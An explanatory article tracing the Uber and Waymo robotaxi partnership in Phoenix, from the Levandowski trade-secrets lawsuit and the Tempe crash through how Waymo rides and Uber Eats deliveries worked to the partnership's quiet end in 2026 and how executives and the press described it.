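# The end of the Uber and Waymo robotaxi partnership in Phoenix

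## Who are Uber and Waymo, and how did they become partners?

Uber and Waymo are American companies that sell car rides through phone apps. People driving their own cars provide most of Uber's rides, while Waymo's cars drive themselves. From October 2023 to May 2026, someone who ordered an Uber in Phoenix, Arizona, might get a driverless Waymo. Waymo's cars stayed on Uber's app in Austin and Atlanta after the Phoenix partnership ended.

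Uber and Waymo both date from 2009, as Waymo (2023) noted when the two companies announced their partnership. Uber is a ride-hailing app that matches riders with cars and sets the fare. Waymo began as a project inside Google and became a separate company under Google's parent, Alphabet, in December 2016. It runs robotaxis, which are cars that carry paying passengers without a human driver. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis over a software fault in 2026, which gives a rough idea of its size today, according to AutoTechInsight's *Uber and Waymo end robo-taxi partnership in Phoenix*.

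There are two ways to make money from a robotaxi, and the difference between them explains most of this story. One is to run both the cars and the app, as Waymo does wherever it takes direct bookings (orders through its own app). Waymo then keeps the fare but pays for the cars and for fleet operations, which include charging, cleaning, repairing and parking them. An empty car costs nearly as much as a full one, so profit depends heavily on utilisation, the share of a car's available time spent carrying paying passengers.

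The other way is to be an aggregator, a platform that sells rides in cars run by many companies and keeps a commission, or share of the fare. Uber has taken this role with robotaxis. By May 2023 its app offered cars from Motional, a joint venture of Hyundai and the parts maker Aptiv, in Las Vegas, according to The Verge's *Uber teams up with Waymo to add robotaxis to its app*. In 2024 Uber announced plans to add cars from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. Uber's network is a hybrid one, meaning that human drivers and robotaxis serve the same requests on one app.

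Uber did not start out wanting to be an aggregator of other companies' robotaxis, though. For five years it tried to build its own.

### From investment to rivalry

The idea of putting Google's cars on Uber's app is ten years older than the Phoenix deal. In 2013 the venture-capital arm of what is now Alphabet put $258 million into Uber, according to ABS-CBN's *Uber vs Google*, and David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, joined Uber's board. Travis Kalanick, who co-founded Uber and was its chief executive in 2013, later testified that the plan was for Uber to use Google's self-driving cars in its service.

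Kalanick said the trouble started in 2014, when he heard rumours that Google meant to launch its own ride-hailing service. He was defending himself in court when he said this, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But internal Google documents revealed at the same trial included plans to "consume" all of Uber's profits by 2025, as the Associated Press reported in CBS News' *Ex-Uber CEO Weaves Tale Of Google Betrayal In Legal Battle*.

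Kalanick tried without success to reach Google co-founder Larry Page. In early 2015, he hired a group of roboticists from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and set up a self-driving unit, which became the Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). Page was not pleased. According to Kalanick, he asked, "Why are you doing my thing?" (Transport Topics, *Uber’s Kalanick*, 2018). Drummond left Uber's board in August 2016.

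Kalanick told the jury that leadership in driverless cars was "existential" for Uber (Bayles, 2018, *Kalanick Tells Jury Self-Driving Cars Are 'Winner-Take-All'*). A rival with driverless cars and its own app wouldn't have to pay drivers or rely on Uber.

### The trade-secrets lawsuit

Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. The case centred on lidar, a sensor that bounces laser beams off surrounding objects and times the reflections to build a three-dimensional picture. In *A note on our lawsuit against Otto and Uber* (2017), Waymo alleged that Anthony Levandowski, one of the founding engineers of Google's self-driving project, had taken its lidar designs when he left, and that Uber was using them.

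In *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al*, Judge Alsup (2017) gives the most careful account of what Levandowski did. On 11 December 2015, Levandowski installed the software that gave access to Waymo's design files and downloaded more than 14,000 of them, 9.7 gigabytes in all. Three days later he attached a portable drive to the laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop. In January he told a colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at a new company, founded that company (Otto, a self-driving truck startup), and resigned without notice.

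Uber's executives were already drawing up milestones for the new venture two weeks before Levandowski resigned. In August 2016 Uber bought Otto for about $680 million, most of which depended on Otto meeting targets. Uber put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving work, and he reported directly to Kalanick.

In December 2016, one of Waymo's lidar component suppliers mistakenly emailed a Waymo employee drawings of a circuit board for Uber. Waymo thought the board looked very much like its own, and the drawings became one of its best pieces of evidence against Uber.

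Alsup found the evidence of the downloading compelling, and concluded that Uber likely knew or at least should have known about it when it bought Otto. It was much less clear whether Uber had used the files. Alsup ruled that not all of the 121 trade secrets Waymo claimed qualified as secrets, that Waymo had traced few of them into Uber's technology, and that the patent claims in its motion had no merit. Searches of Uber's servers had not found the files, but Alsup noted that nothing had prevented Levandowski from consulting them on his own devices. Levandowski was refusing to answer questions, citing his right against self-incrimination. Uber fired him in May 2017. Investors pushed Kalanick out a month later, partly because of the lawsuit.

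By the time the trial opened in San Francisco on 5 February 2018, the case had narrowed to eight alleged trade secrets. Waymo argued that Kalanick and Levandowski had planned Otto together to hold Google's secrets until Uber could buy them. Kalanick said he had simply hired a visionary engineer. The forensic evidence partly supported each side. The co-founder of Stroz Friedberg, an investigations firm Uber had hired to vet the Otto purchase, testified that Levandowski had kept Google material on five discs at home. Levandowski told the firm that he destroyed the discs after telling Kalanick about them. According to the firm's report, Kalanick had replied that he did not want Google's information at Uber and that Levandowski should "do what he needed to do".

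The two sides settled on the fifth day of the trial. Waymo received 0.34% of Uber's equity, worth about $244.8 million at a company valuation of $72 billion, according to Korosec (2018), in *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet’s Waymo Unit*. The usual figure of $245 million is a paper value, because Uber paid no cash and its shares did not yet trade on any exchange. The Japanese investor SoftBank had just bought into Uber at a blended valuation of $54 billion, which would make the same stake worth $184 million, according to IndustryWeek's *Uber agrees to pay Waymo $245 million in equity to settle suit*. Waymo had sought as much as $1.86 billion. Four days of testimony had shown how hard its claims would be to prove, which probably explains much of the difference between that amount and the settlement.

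Uber also promised not to build Waymo's confidential information into its hardware or software, but admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. Dara Khosrowshahi, who had replaced Kalanick as chief executive, expressed regret over the Otto purchase but denied that any trade secrets had reached Uber. His public letter, *Uber and Waymo Reach Settlement* (Khosrowshahi, 2018), accurately described Alphabet as a partner, an important investor and a competitor. The settlement had just made Waymo a shareholder in Uber too.

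Federal prosecutors charged Levandowski himself in 2019 with 33 counts of trade-secret theft, and he pleaded guilty to one. He admitted downloading thousands of files and taking one of them, a document that tracked the project's weekly progress, intending to benefit himself and Uber, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. The plea does not settle whether Uber's lidar copied Waymo's. Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison in August 2020, but President Trump pardoned him the following January, before he had to serve the time.

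### The death in Tempe and the sale of Uber's unit

Five weeks after the settlement, on the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix. It was the first death in the United States involving a self-driving vehicle, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

ATG had more than 1,000 employees by then and kept 40 test cars in Tempe. Arizona law classed Uber as a "transportation network company", a business that uses software to connect passengers with drivers and does not have to own any cars. The people supervising Uber's test cars therefore did not need a commercial driving licence.

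The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking once a collision was imminent, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

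The car was a Volvo whose own emergency braking system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own braking system on, and the car avoided her in 17. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real chance of avoiding her may have been lower.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction. It also faulted Uber for an "inadequate safety culture" and Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight of testing. Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018.

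Uber kept ATG for more than two and a half years after the fatal crash, though news stories often imply that the death led straight to the end of the programme. Money seems to have mattered at least as much. According to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020), the unit was costing Uber roughly $500 million a year, and investors including SoftBank had spent months urging Khosrowshahi to rethink it.

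In December 2020 Uber agreed to give ATG and $400 million in cash to Aurora in return for 26% of the company. Aurora was a startup whose chief executive, Chris Urmson, had once led Google's self-driving team. The deal valued ATG at about $4 billion, 45% less than the year before, according to Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020).

Aurora promised Uber that its self-driving vehicles would launch on Uber's network when they were ready. Uber had stopped trying to build self-driving cars and was now trying to make sure that other companies' cars were available on its app.

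### Waymo in Phoenix before 2023

Meanwhile, in Phoenix, Waymo was building more or less what Kalanick had feared. It began carrying a small group of "early riders" in 2017. In late 2018 it launched Waymo One, a commercial service with its own app, though the cars had safety drivers at first. From the summer of 2019, a few hundred early riders could travel with no one at the wheel if they agreed not to discuss it publicly.

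In 2020, only 5–10% of Waymo's rides were fully driverless, according to Waymo (2020). On 8 October that year, the company opened driverless rides to all existing Waymo One customers, and over the following weeks to the general public. It owned its fleet of more than 300 minivans outright, and the driverless area covered about 50 square miles, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Begins Fully Driverless Rides for All Arizona Customers*. By May 2023, the area had grown to more than 180 square miles.

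Waymo had also tried offering its cars through Lyft, Uber's main American competitor. In May 2019, when Waymo One had just over 1,000 riders, Waymo agreed to place 10 cars on Lyft's app. Lyft users in metro Phoenix could choose a Waymo for eligible trips. Waymo wrote in *Partnering with Lyft to serve more riders in Metro Phoenix* (2019) that it wanted to introduce more people to the technology and collect their feedback.

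Accounts differ on why that arrangement ended. The Verge reported only that it ended in 2020, during the pandemic. The Associated Press, in a story that Value The Markets also ran as *Waymo's robotaxi expansion will get a Lyft in Nashville next year*, reported that it ended after Waymo had finished testing in Phoenix and opened its own app to everyone. Both could be right, since Waymo opened the app during the pandemic. The second account suggests that Waymo needed a partner's customers less once anyone could book with it directly, but an arrangement involving ten cars in a test phase is weak evidence of the company's strategy.

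### What each company wanted in 2023

After the lawsuit, Waymo and Uber first worked together on freight. In June 2022 they agreed to connect Waymo's self-driving trucks to Uber Freight, Uber's service for shippers, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). On 23 May 2023 they announced that Waymo's cars would be available on the Uber app in Phoenix.

Waymo wanted riders for its cars, and Uber had riders but no longer had a self-driving programme. Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said that Uber's customer network gave Waymo "an opportunity to reach even more people". Waymo had said something similar about Lyft four years earlier. Khosrowshahi said that fully autonomous driving was quickly becoming part of everyday life, and that he was excited to bring Waymo's technology to Uber's platform.

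These are press-release statements, and neither executive mentioned money. Liedtke (2023), in *Waymo, Uber set aside past rift to team up on self-driving taxis*, was blunter about Uber's interest, writing that driverless cars could raise its profits by reducing the need for human drivers, who take a portion of each fare. Liedtke also noted that Waymo was already competing with Uber for passengers in Phoenix.

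## How did Waymo rides on the Uber app work in Phoenix?

Waymo described the agreement of 23 May 2023 as a multi-year partnership and promised to put a "set number" of its cars on Uber's app later that year, for rides and food deliveries. Uber did not get exclusive rights to offer Waymo rides in the city, and Waymo would keep taking direct bookings through Waymo One.

Neither company would give the set number of vehicles. Waymo spokesperson Katherine Barna declined to disclose it to The Verge but said the vehicles would not be exclusive to Uber. She could have meant that each car would switch between the two apps, or that Waymo would keep part of its fleet for its own customers. The companies' later statements fit the second reading better and suggest that Waymo set some cars aside for Uber's customers. In its launch announcement, *Autonomous Rides Are Arriving On Uber With Waymo In Arizona*,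 Uber wrote that customers might get a Waymo if a "dedicated" one was available. When the rides ended, Waymo said it had "integrated these vehicles back into our Phoenix fleet", as Quartz (2026) reported.

### The service area

Waymo had expanded its service area just before the announcement. On 4 May 2023, it joined its separate areas in downtown Phoenix and the suburbs to the east, according to Waymo's *Phoenix service area expanded* (2023). Customers could then ride across the combined area, which included downtown Phoenix, Tempe, Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale. Waymo warned them that higher demand might make waits longer at first.

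By October, when rides on Uber began, the service area had grown to more than 225 square miles. It included two stations on the Sky Train, which runs to the terminals at Phoenix Sky Harbor International Airport. Waymo was giving 10,000 or more rides in the region each week, and over 1,000 of them started or ended at the airport, according to Waymo (2023).

### Ordering a ride

Waymo rides on Uber began on 26 October 2023. Customers requested a car in Uber's app as usual, and could be sent a Waymo if they chose UberX (the standard service), Uber Green, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric. None of these services guaranteed a robotaxi. The trip had to start and end inside Waymo's service area, and one of the dedicated vehicles had to be free.

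Customers could improve their chances of getting a driverless car by turning on a setting under "Ride Preferences", according to Intelligent Transport's *Waymo’s autonomous service now available for Uber customers in Metro Phoenix* (2023). They might also get one without ever changing the setting.

When the app found a suitable Waymo, it notified the customer, who could accept the car or decline it and have a human driver instead. The car set off only after the customer accepted.

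Uber had good reason to ask first. Cruise had just paused its driverless service nationwide after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in California and dragged her 20 feet. Phoenix-area residents interviewed for Phoenix New Times' *Uber partners with Waymo in Arizona to offer autonomous rides* had mixed opinions. Lenora Treacy of Chandler was anxious before her first Waymo ride but came to prefer it to riding in a stranger's car. Richard Elza said he didn't trust Waymos and that one had turned left across his path while he had a green light.

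Customers saw the fare before the ride and paid the same as for the Uber service they had requested, according to Engadget's *Uber starts offering fully autonomous Waymo rides in Phoenix*. Uber therefore set the price of rides in a competitor's cars. Waymo later told Uber customers in Austin and Atlanta that its rides don't require tipping, and this was presumably also true in Phoenix, where there was no driver to tip. If so, people who normally tipped would have paid a little less in total for a Waymo than for an UberX with a human driver.

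After the customer accepted, Waymo's software chose a pickup point away from busy or confusing places where possible, so the customer sometimes had to walk a short distance. The customer tapped a prompt in Uber's app to unlock the car, an electric Jaguar I-PACE, then got in and tapped another button to start the ride. Customers did not need a Waymo account or Waymo's app, according to Electrek's *Call an Uber in Phoenix and a driverless car might show up*. They could get help at any hour through Uber's app or from inside the car.

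The smaller details of a Phoenix ride were probably much the same as in Austin and Atlanta, where customers later used the same app and rode in the same model of car. According to the companies' instructions for those cities, the car showed the customer's initials on its roof to help them find it, and it waited seven minutes for them to board. It held up to four passengers, none of them in the driver's seat. Customers could rate the trip afterwards, as on any other Uber ride, according to Uber's *Your autonomous ride is arriving now*.

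Uber's human drivers took the trips that Waymo's cars couldn't, which made Phoenix an early test of the hybrid network Uber wanted. Khosrowshahi wrote on launch day that he expected the numbers of human drivers and driverless cars on Uber to grow "side by side, for quite a long time", as Engadget reported.

### Who ran the cars

Uber's app passed the customer's request to Waymo, which dispatched one of its own vehicles, according to TTNews' *Waymo, Uber Team Up on Robotaxis in Phoenix*. Before allowing the cars on its network, Uber reviewed Waymo's approach to safety against its own guidelines.

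Waymo almost certainly charged, cleaned and repaired the cars, although the companies did not specify this when they announced the Phoenix service. Waymo was already responsible for this work on the rest of its Phoenix fleet. When the companies extended their partnership to Austin and Atlanta, Waymo (2024) listed cleaning, repair and depot work as services that Uber would provide under the expanded deal, which suggests that Uber had not been doing this work in Phoenix.

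### Food deliveries

The 2023 agreement covered deliveries as well as rides, but deliveries started later. Uber Eats, Uber's food-delivery service, began using Waymo's cars in Tempe, Mesa and Chandler on 3 April 2024, according to *Uber and Waymo Launch Autonomous Deliveries in Phoenix* (Zych, 2024). Only selected restaurants took part at first, including Princess Pita, Filiberto's and BoSa Donuts. An Uber spokesperson said more would join within weeks.

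A customer ordering in the area saw a message that an autonomous vehicle might deliver the food, and could opt out at checkout. If Uber matched the order with a Waymo, the app notified the customer. When the car arrived, the customer had to go out to it, unlock it by phone and take the food from the boot (Waymo, 2024). The customer did not pay a tip, but Uber's standard fees still applied, according to NBC Bay Area's *Waymo self-driving cars are delivering Uber Eats orders for first time*.

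Phoenix was the seventh location where Uber Eats used driverless delivery. Elsewhere, it had used vehicles from four other companies, including small delivery robots from Serve Robotics. The Waymo deliveries lasted about 13 months. They ended in May 2025, a year before the rides did, according to TTNews' *Uber, Waymo end Phoenix robotaxi pilot on Uber app*.

### Two apps for the same cars

Phoenix was the only city where people could book a Waymo through either Uber or Waymo's own app, according to The Next Web's *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after nearly three years*. Waymo took direct bookings in San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Silicon UK reported that the company said in 2024 it had no plans to work with Uber there. Uber has exclusive rights to offer Waymo rides in Austin and Atlanta.

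This overlap left Uber in a rather weak position in Phoenix. Anyone who wanted a driverless car was better off with Waymo One, which offered only Waymos. Uber customers couldn't count on getting one even if they had switched on the preference, because there were few dedicated cars and the area was large. Uber better suited people who just wanted a ride and were happy to try a Waymo if one came.

That may have been all Waymo wanted from it. At the launch, Mawakana said the partnership gave Uber's riders "the chance to experience the Waymo Driver", Waymo's name for its self-driving system. Tens of thousands of people already used Waymo's service in Phoenix every month, so it did not need Uber to establish itself there.

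### How many cars and how many trips?

Uber said when the partnership ended that it had reached "just over a dozen vehicles", according to Reuters' *Uber, Waymo end robotaxi partnership in Phoenix* (2026). Waymo said there had been "hundreds of thousands of trips with Uber". That seems like a lot of trips for so few vehicles, so the two figures need checking against each other.

If "just over a dozen" means 13 cars, 200,000 trips would work out to about 17 trips per car per day. "Hundreds of thousands" should mean at least that many trips. Rides began on 26 October 2023 and ended at some point in May 2026, so the service ran for about 930 days, give or take two weeks, or 12,090 car-days. The table shows how the answer changes with a higher total or a smaller average fleet.

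| Total trips | Trips per car per day with 13 cars throughout | Trips per car per day with an average of 10 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 17 | 22 |
| 300,000 | 25 | 32 |
| 500,000 | 41 | 54 |

Seventeen trips a day is normal for a Waymo. According to Quartz, the company had roughly 4,000 cars in mid-2026 and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, or about 18 per car per day. Twenty-five trips a day is possible but busy, since each car would have to start a new trip every 58 minutes around the clock, with charging and cleaning in between. A total of 500,000 trips is very hard to believe, because each car would have had to start one every 35 minutes for two and a half years. The two companies' figures are therefore compatible if the total was towards the low end of "hundreds of thousands".

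Waymo said its cars had made "tens of thousands of trips" on Uber by 3 April 2024, after 160 days. That is roughly consistent with thirteen cars making 17 trips a day, which would come to about 35,000 trips.

This estimate could be off for several reasons. Uber's wording suggests that a dozen or so cars was the peak, and if the programme started with fewer, each would have had to make more trips to reach the same total. Waymo has not published the exact number of trips, and its count may include food deliveries, which would mean fewer passenger rides. If Waymo sometimes sent Uber's customers cars from the rest of its fleet, the dedicated cars were less busy than the table implies.

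Still, if the estimate is roughly right, each car on Uber made about as many trips as the average Waymo car, so a shortage of customers is unlikely to have been the main problem. The trip count does not show how far the cars drove empty between customers, and empty driving tends to be a problem for small dedicated fleets.

The programme was a very small part of Waymo's business, even in Phoenix. The 200,000 Uber trips over two and a half years work out at about 1,500 a week, while Waymo was already giving more than 10,000 rides a week in the area before the Uber rides began. By 2026, Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week across all its cities, so it needed less than three days to give 200,000. In California alone, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, according to the state regulator's data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty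 Miles Are Piling Up*. At that rate, about 51,000 a day, its Californian cars could give 200,000 rides in about four days.

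## What ended in Phoenix, and when?

Uber customers in Phoenix took their last Waymo rides in May 2026, though neither company has published the exact day. The public did not find out until the companies confirmed the ending on 29 or 30 June, the date most news stories carry.

The arrangement ended in two stages. Uber Eats stopped using Waymo's cars in May 2025, and Uber stopped offering rides in them a year later, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber and Waymo End Robotaxi Deal in Phoenix* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. In late June, riders noticed that Waymo's cars had disappeared from Uber's app. Both companies confirmed this to TechCrunch on 29 June. Reuters reported it the same day, and Bloomberg published its own story after questioning Uber.

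By then, the rides had been over for 29 to 59 days, depending on the day in May. Few people had noticed, which isn't very surprising because Uber had never guaranteed anyone a Waymo. A customer who kept getting human drivers could easily have assumed it was chance.

Neither company seems to have announced the ending publicly before TechCrunch's story. Waymo posted nothing about it in its running list of news for app users, but it had not posted about the start of the Uber rides in 2023 either, so the omission is poor evidence that Waymo wanted to hide the ending. The change did not affect people who booked directly with Waymo, but Uber's customers might have wanted to know about it.

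Many reports describe the partnership as lasting nearly three years, which is right if counted from its announcement in May 2023. Customers could take the rides for a little over two and a half years, starting in October 2023.

### What each company said

Uber gave the only explicit reason for the split, telling TechCrunch that the Phoenix partnership had reached its contracted end date, Quartz reported. In its written statement, Uber called Phoenix its first pilot market with Waymo and "an intentionally limited deployment". It said it had learned a lot there, which helped it expand quickly in Austin and Atlanta, where its customers can use hundreds of Waymo's cars. It also said it would bring another company's robotaxis to Phoenix.

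The 2023 announcement supports the claim that Uber and Waymo meant the programme to be small. Waymo promised only a "set number" of cars at the time, so Uber did not invent the limit later to play down the ending.

The dates also fit Uber's claim about the contract. Waymo had described the 2023 deal as multi-year, and a three-year term starting with the announcement on 23 May 2023 would have ended in May 2026, the month the rides ended. The deliveries stopped in May 2025, two years after the announcement. One would expect these dates if rides and deliveries each had a fixed term, but the match could be a coincidence, and the companies may have signed the contract on another date.

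Uber's claim that it learned lessons in Phoenix for Austin and Atlanta is more plausible for some parts of the work than for others. In Phoenix, Uber practiced offering customers a driverless car, letting them decline it, and getting them into it without a driver's help. It probably learned much less about running a depot, which it had to do in the two newer cities.

Waymo did not give a reason. It called the programme "a productive pilot" that had "paved the way for future expansions and partnerships across the globe", thanked the Uber customers who had ridden in its cars, and said it looked forward to continuing to serve Phoenix. *Waymo and Uber close chapter on robotaxi partnership in Phoenix, AZ* (Alvarez, 2026) quotes both statements at length.

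Uber and Waymo had extended their partnership to two more cities, both in the United States, and were preparing to compete with each other in London. "Across the globe" is therefore an exaggeration if it refers to the partnership with Uber, but Waymo may have meant its partnerships with other companies.

The two statements are consistent but leave different impressions. Uber told reporters how few cars there had been, which made the loss look minor, while Waymo gave the number of trips, "hundreds of thousands", which made the programme look like a success.

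Neither company disclosed how long the contract was, whether anyone had offered to renew it, or who had declined. The expiry date explains why the rides stopped in May, but companies can usually extend a contract they are happy with. Waymo may have wanted its cars back, Uber may have decided that a dozen cars were not worth the trouble, or perhaps neither side asked for an extension. The companies' statements are consistent with all three explanations.

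### Where the cars went

Waymo returned the cars to the rest of its Phoenix fleet. Engadget's *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* quoted Waymo's full statement, which said the cars would "continue to serve riders through Waymo", including in its work with the transit-software company Via and the delivery company DoorDash.

Bloomberg's story, as carried by Insurance Journal, gives the impression that Waymo was moving the cars specifically to the DoorDash and Via work. Waymo's own wording suggests that they joined its general fleet, which does that work and also takes direct bookings. Either way, the dozen or so cars were only about 0.3% of the roughly 4,000 that Waymo had at the time.

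The DoorDash and Via arrangements both began in the autumn of 2025, so Waymo did not set them up to use cars that Uber no longer wanted.

DoorDash, which competes with Uber Eats, announced on 16 October 2025 that it was testing deliveries by Waymo in the Phoenix area, starting with orders from DashMart, its own chain of convenience and grocery stores (DoorDash, 2025). The service opened to customers on 2 December. Customers who order from a participating DashMart and pick the "Standard" delivery option may get a Waymo, according to Waymo (2025). DoorDash's software assigns each order to a Waymo, a human courier or some other kind of delivery machine. If a Waymo comes, the customer collects the order from the boot, as Uber Eats customers had done.

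Nicole Gavel, Waymo's head of business development, said Waymo was bringing its "proven delivery experience" to the new partnership. Much of that experience presumably came from its 13 months with Uber Eats.

Waymo has not said why its arrangement with Uber Eats ended. It may have dropped Uber Eats in favour of its rival DoorDash, but five months passed between the last Uber Eats delivery and DoorDash's announcement.

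Deliveries help Waymo by keeping its cars in use when few people want rides (Bloomberg Government, *Driverless Waymos Set to Deliver DoorDash Orders in Phoenix*, 2025). A promotion run by DoorDash and Waymo seems to have had the same purpose. Until the end of 2025, members of DoorDash's subscription scheme in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco could get $10 off one Waymo ride a month if they booked on a weekday between 2 a.m. and 2 p.m. Waymo had told its San Francisco riders in 2023 that nights and weekends were among its busier times. The discount therefore steered people towards quieter hours in the three cities where they could book with Waymo directly.

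**Via** sells software that cities use to run public transport. One of its customers is Chandler, a suburb south-east of Phoenix, whose Chandler Flex service works like a shared taxi. Passengers request a trip on an app and walk to a nearby "virtual bus stop", where a minivan picks them up. The service runs on weekdays from 5.30 a.m. to 9 p.m. and costs $2 a trip. It had given nearly 120,000 rides since opening in June 2022.

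On 18 September 2025, Chandler began using Waymo's cars as extra capacity. When the service is busy, the app may offer a passenger a Waymo instead of a minivan, according to the City of Chandler (2025). The passenger then books the ride in Waymo's app, which requires a Waymo account. The city set the fare for these trips at $1 for a limited time. Chandler said this was the first time a US public transit network had directly included Waymo's cars. Via (2025) said the agreement would make it easy for other cities using its software to do the same.

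Waymo gains customers of its own through the Chandler arrangement, because Chandler Flex passengers need a Waymo account before their first ride and can use it afterwards for ordinary trips. Uber customers could ride in a Waymo for two and a half years without opening Waymo's app.

### What changed for people in Phoenix

Uber no longer offers Waymo rides in Phoenix. Anyone who wants one has to use Waymo's app, which is open to everyone in the area, according to Waymo's *Redefine how you move around Phoenix*. Waymo extended its service area around Chandler in 2026.

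Riders mainly lose convenience, because Waymo's app can't offer a human driver instead. A rider who faces a long wait or is going outside the service area has to switch to another app. They may also pay a different fare, because Waymo doesn't have to match UberX prices.

In return, riders get an app on which every car is a Waymo, and they sometimes get a newer model. In 2026 Waymo started carrying passengers in Phoenix in the Ojai, a van built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr. The Next Web reported that each Ojai costs about $75,000 less to produce than the Jaguar I-PACE that Uber's customers rode in.

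Few people will have noticed the end of the partnership, because it took no Waymos off the road and human drivers had always handled nearly all of Uber's trips in Phoenix.

### How the press told the story

News outlets gave different accounts based on the same two statements. Some described a break-up, including The Next Web, which called it a "quiet breakup" and concluded that "one of them decided there was no longer a reason to share" Phoenix. "Quiet" is fair, because the news came out through riders and reporters. But neither company said that one side had made the decision, and The Next Web did not say which side it meant.

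BGR's *Uber And Waymo Broke Up In This Major US City* also described a break-up in its headline, but its text was much milder. It reported that the contract and the pilot had ended, and that Waymo's cars were still on Uber in Austin and Atlanta. Those remaining cars are the main problem with calling the news a break-up, since Uber had lost access to about a dozen Waymos and still had hundreds.

The word looked more apt in July, when Uber confirmed that Waymo planned to launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, as reported in Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. But Uber said the existing cars would stay on its app until at least May 2028. Those plans make it easier to believe that Waymo was also happy to leave Uber in Phoenix, but they are not direct evidence of who ended what there.

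Other outlets described the completion of a pilot. TTNews printed the same Bloomberg report as Insurance Journal but used "pilot" in its headline where Insurance Journal had "deal". "Pilot" is closer to the companies' own account, since both used the word, but it suits the number of cars better than the length of the programme. Uber and Waymo had launched in Austin and Atlanta by the middle of 2025, so the pilot continued for most of a year after the larger services it was supposed to prepare for had opened. Reporting only that the pilot ended also leaves out the question of renewal, which the companies didn't address either.

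Neither company cited Waymo's software recall as a reason for ending the partnership, although Reuters closed its report by noting that the end "follows" the recall, which could suggest a connection. Quartz, writing at the end of June, placed Waymo's latest recalls in "recent weeks", so the rides on Uber may have stopped before some of the recall news came out.

Engadget offered the most distinctive interpretation, suggesting that Uber might be turning from outside partners to its own robotaxis, such as the car it is developing with the electric-car maker Lucid and the self-driving company Nuro. Uber's statement doesn't support this very well, because it said the next robotaxi service in Phoenix would be with another autonomous vehicle provider, which sounds like one partner replacing another. Uber had not named the provider, so Engadget could still have been right about the car, but Uber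 would then be relying on Lucid and Nuro, which are also outside partners.

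## What friction did Uber's executives show in public?

A year before the Phoenix rides ended, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, was praising Waymo to investors. About 100 Waymo cars had been on Uber's app in Austin since early March 2025. In prepared remarks on 7 May, he wrote that they were "busier than over 99% of all drivers in Austin" by completed trips per day, as The Verge reported in *Uber says Waymo is outperforming its human drivers in Austin* (2025). He repeated the comparison to analysts that day and added that Waymo's safety record was "second to none", according to the transcript of Uber's *Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025).

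The 99% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a robotaxi can work day and night, while many Uber drivers work part-time. The comparison also reflected well on Uber, because its app found the customers. Khosrowshahi credited "the team on the ground" in Austin, which repaired, cleaned and recharged the cars for Uber. Only his remark about safety was purely a compliment to Waymo.

According to Jones (2025), in *Uber CEO*, he had said at a conference 12 days earlier that driverless cars would have to be around 10 times safer than human drivers before people trusted them.

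### "Far from capable"

By February 2026 Khosrowshahi had become more critical, though he did not criticize Waymo by name. In Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), he listed five "misconceptions" about driverless cars, including the idea that they would soon handle every trip. He wrote that despite "incredible progress", driverless cars were "still far from capable" of being as reliable and widely available as customers and cities expect.

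Electrek's *Uber turns on Waymo as it pours $10B+ into owning robotaxi alternatives* later quoted this line without the part about availability, which makes it sound more like a complaint about the cars' driving. Khosrowshahi's examples were all about whether customers could get a car. He described "AV deserts", less affluent places that robotaxi companies did not serve, such as Oakland and parts of the East Bay, near San Francisco. Uber's human drivers had picked up people stranded by a power cut in San Francisco just before Christmas. During winter storms in January, Uber had taken driverless cars off its app in Austin, Atlanta and Dallas at its partners' request.

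He also wrote that at peak times, customers of San Francisco's robotaxi-only services waited at least 25% longer on average than Uber's customers. Yet he cited Austin and Atlanta, where Uber's robotaxis were Waymos, as proof that driverless cars worked well on Uber. In these remarks, he objected to Waymo selling rides without Uber but didn't criticize how its cars drove.

### The spring of 2026

In April 2026 Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, posted a video on X of what he called a "scary" encounter with a Waymo in San Francisco. The Waymo appeared to overtake a city bus in the wrong lane and squeeze between the bus and Neppalli's car. "Big fan of AVs, but perception ≠ judgment," he wrote. "Edge cases matter!" He meant that a car can detect everything around it and still make a bad decision.

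This post was the most direct public criticism of Waymo's driving by an Uber executive before the Phoenix rides ended. One video can show that a Waymo made a dangerous move, but not how often Waymos make such moves or whether human drivers make them more often. Electrek's article about the post reported no reply from Waymo.

On 6 May, a year after the praise for Austin, Khosrowshahi left Waymo out of the section on driverless cars in Uber's *Q1 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026). He named more than a dozen other companies, including Zoox, Motional, WeRide and Nvidia. He was mostly listing new deals and launches, and Uber may have had no Waymo news that quarter, so the omission may not have been a snub. But it suited Uber, which wanted investors to see how many other partners it had.

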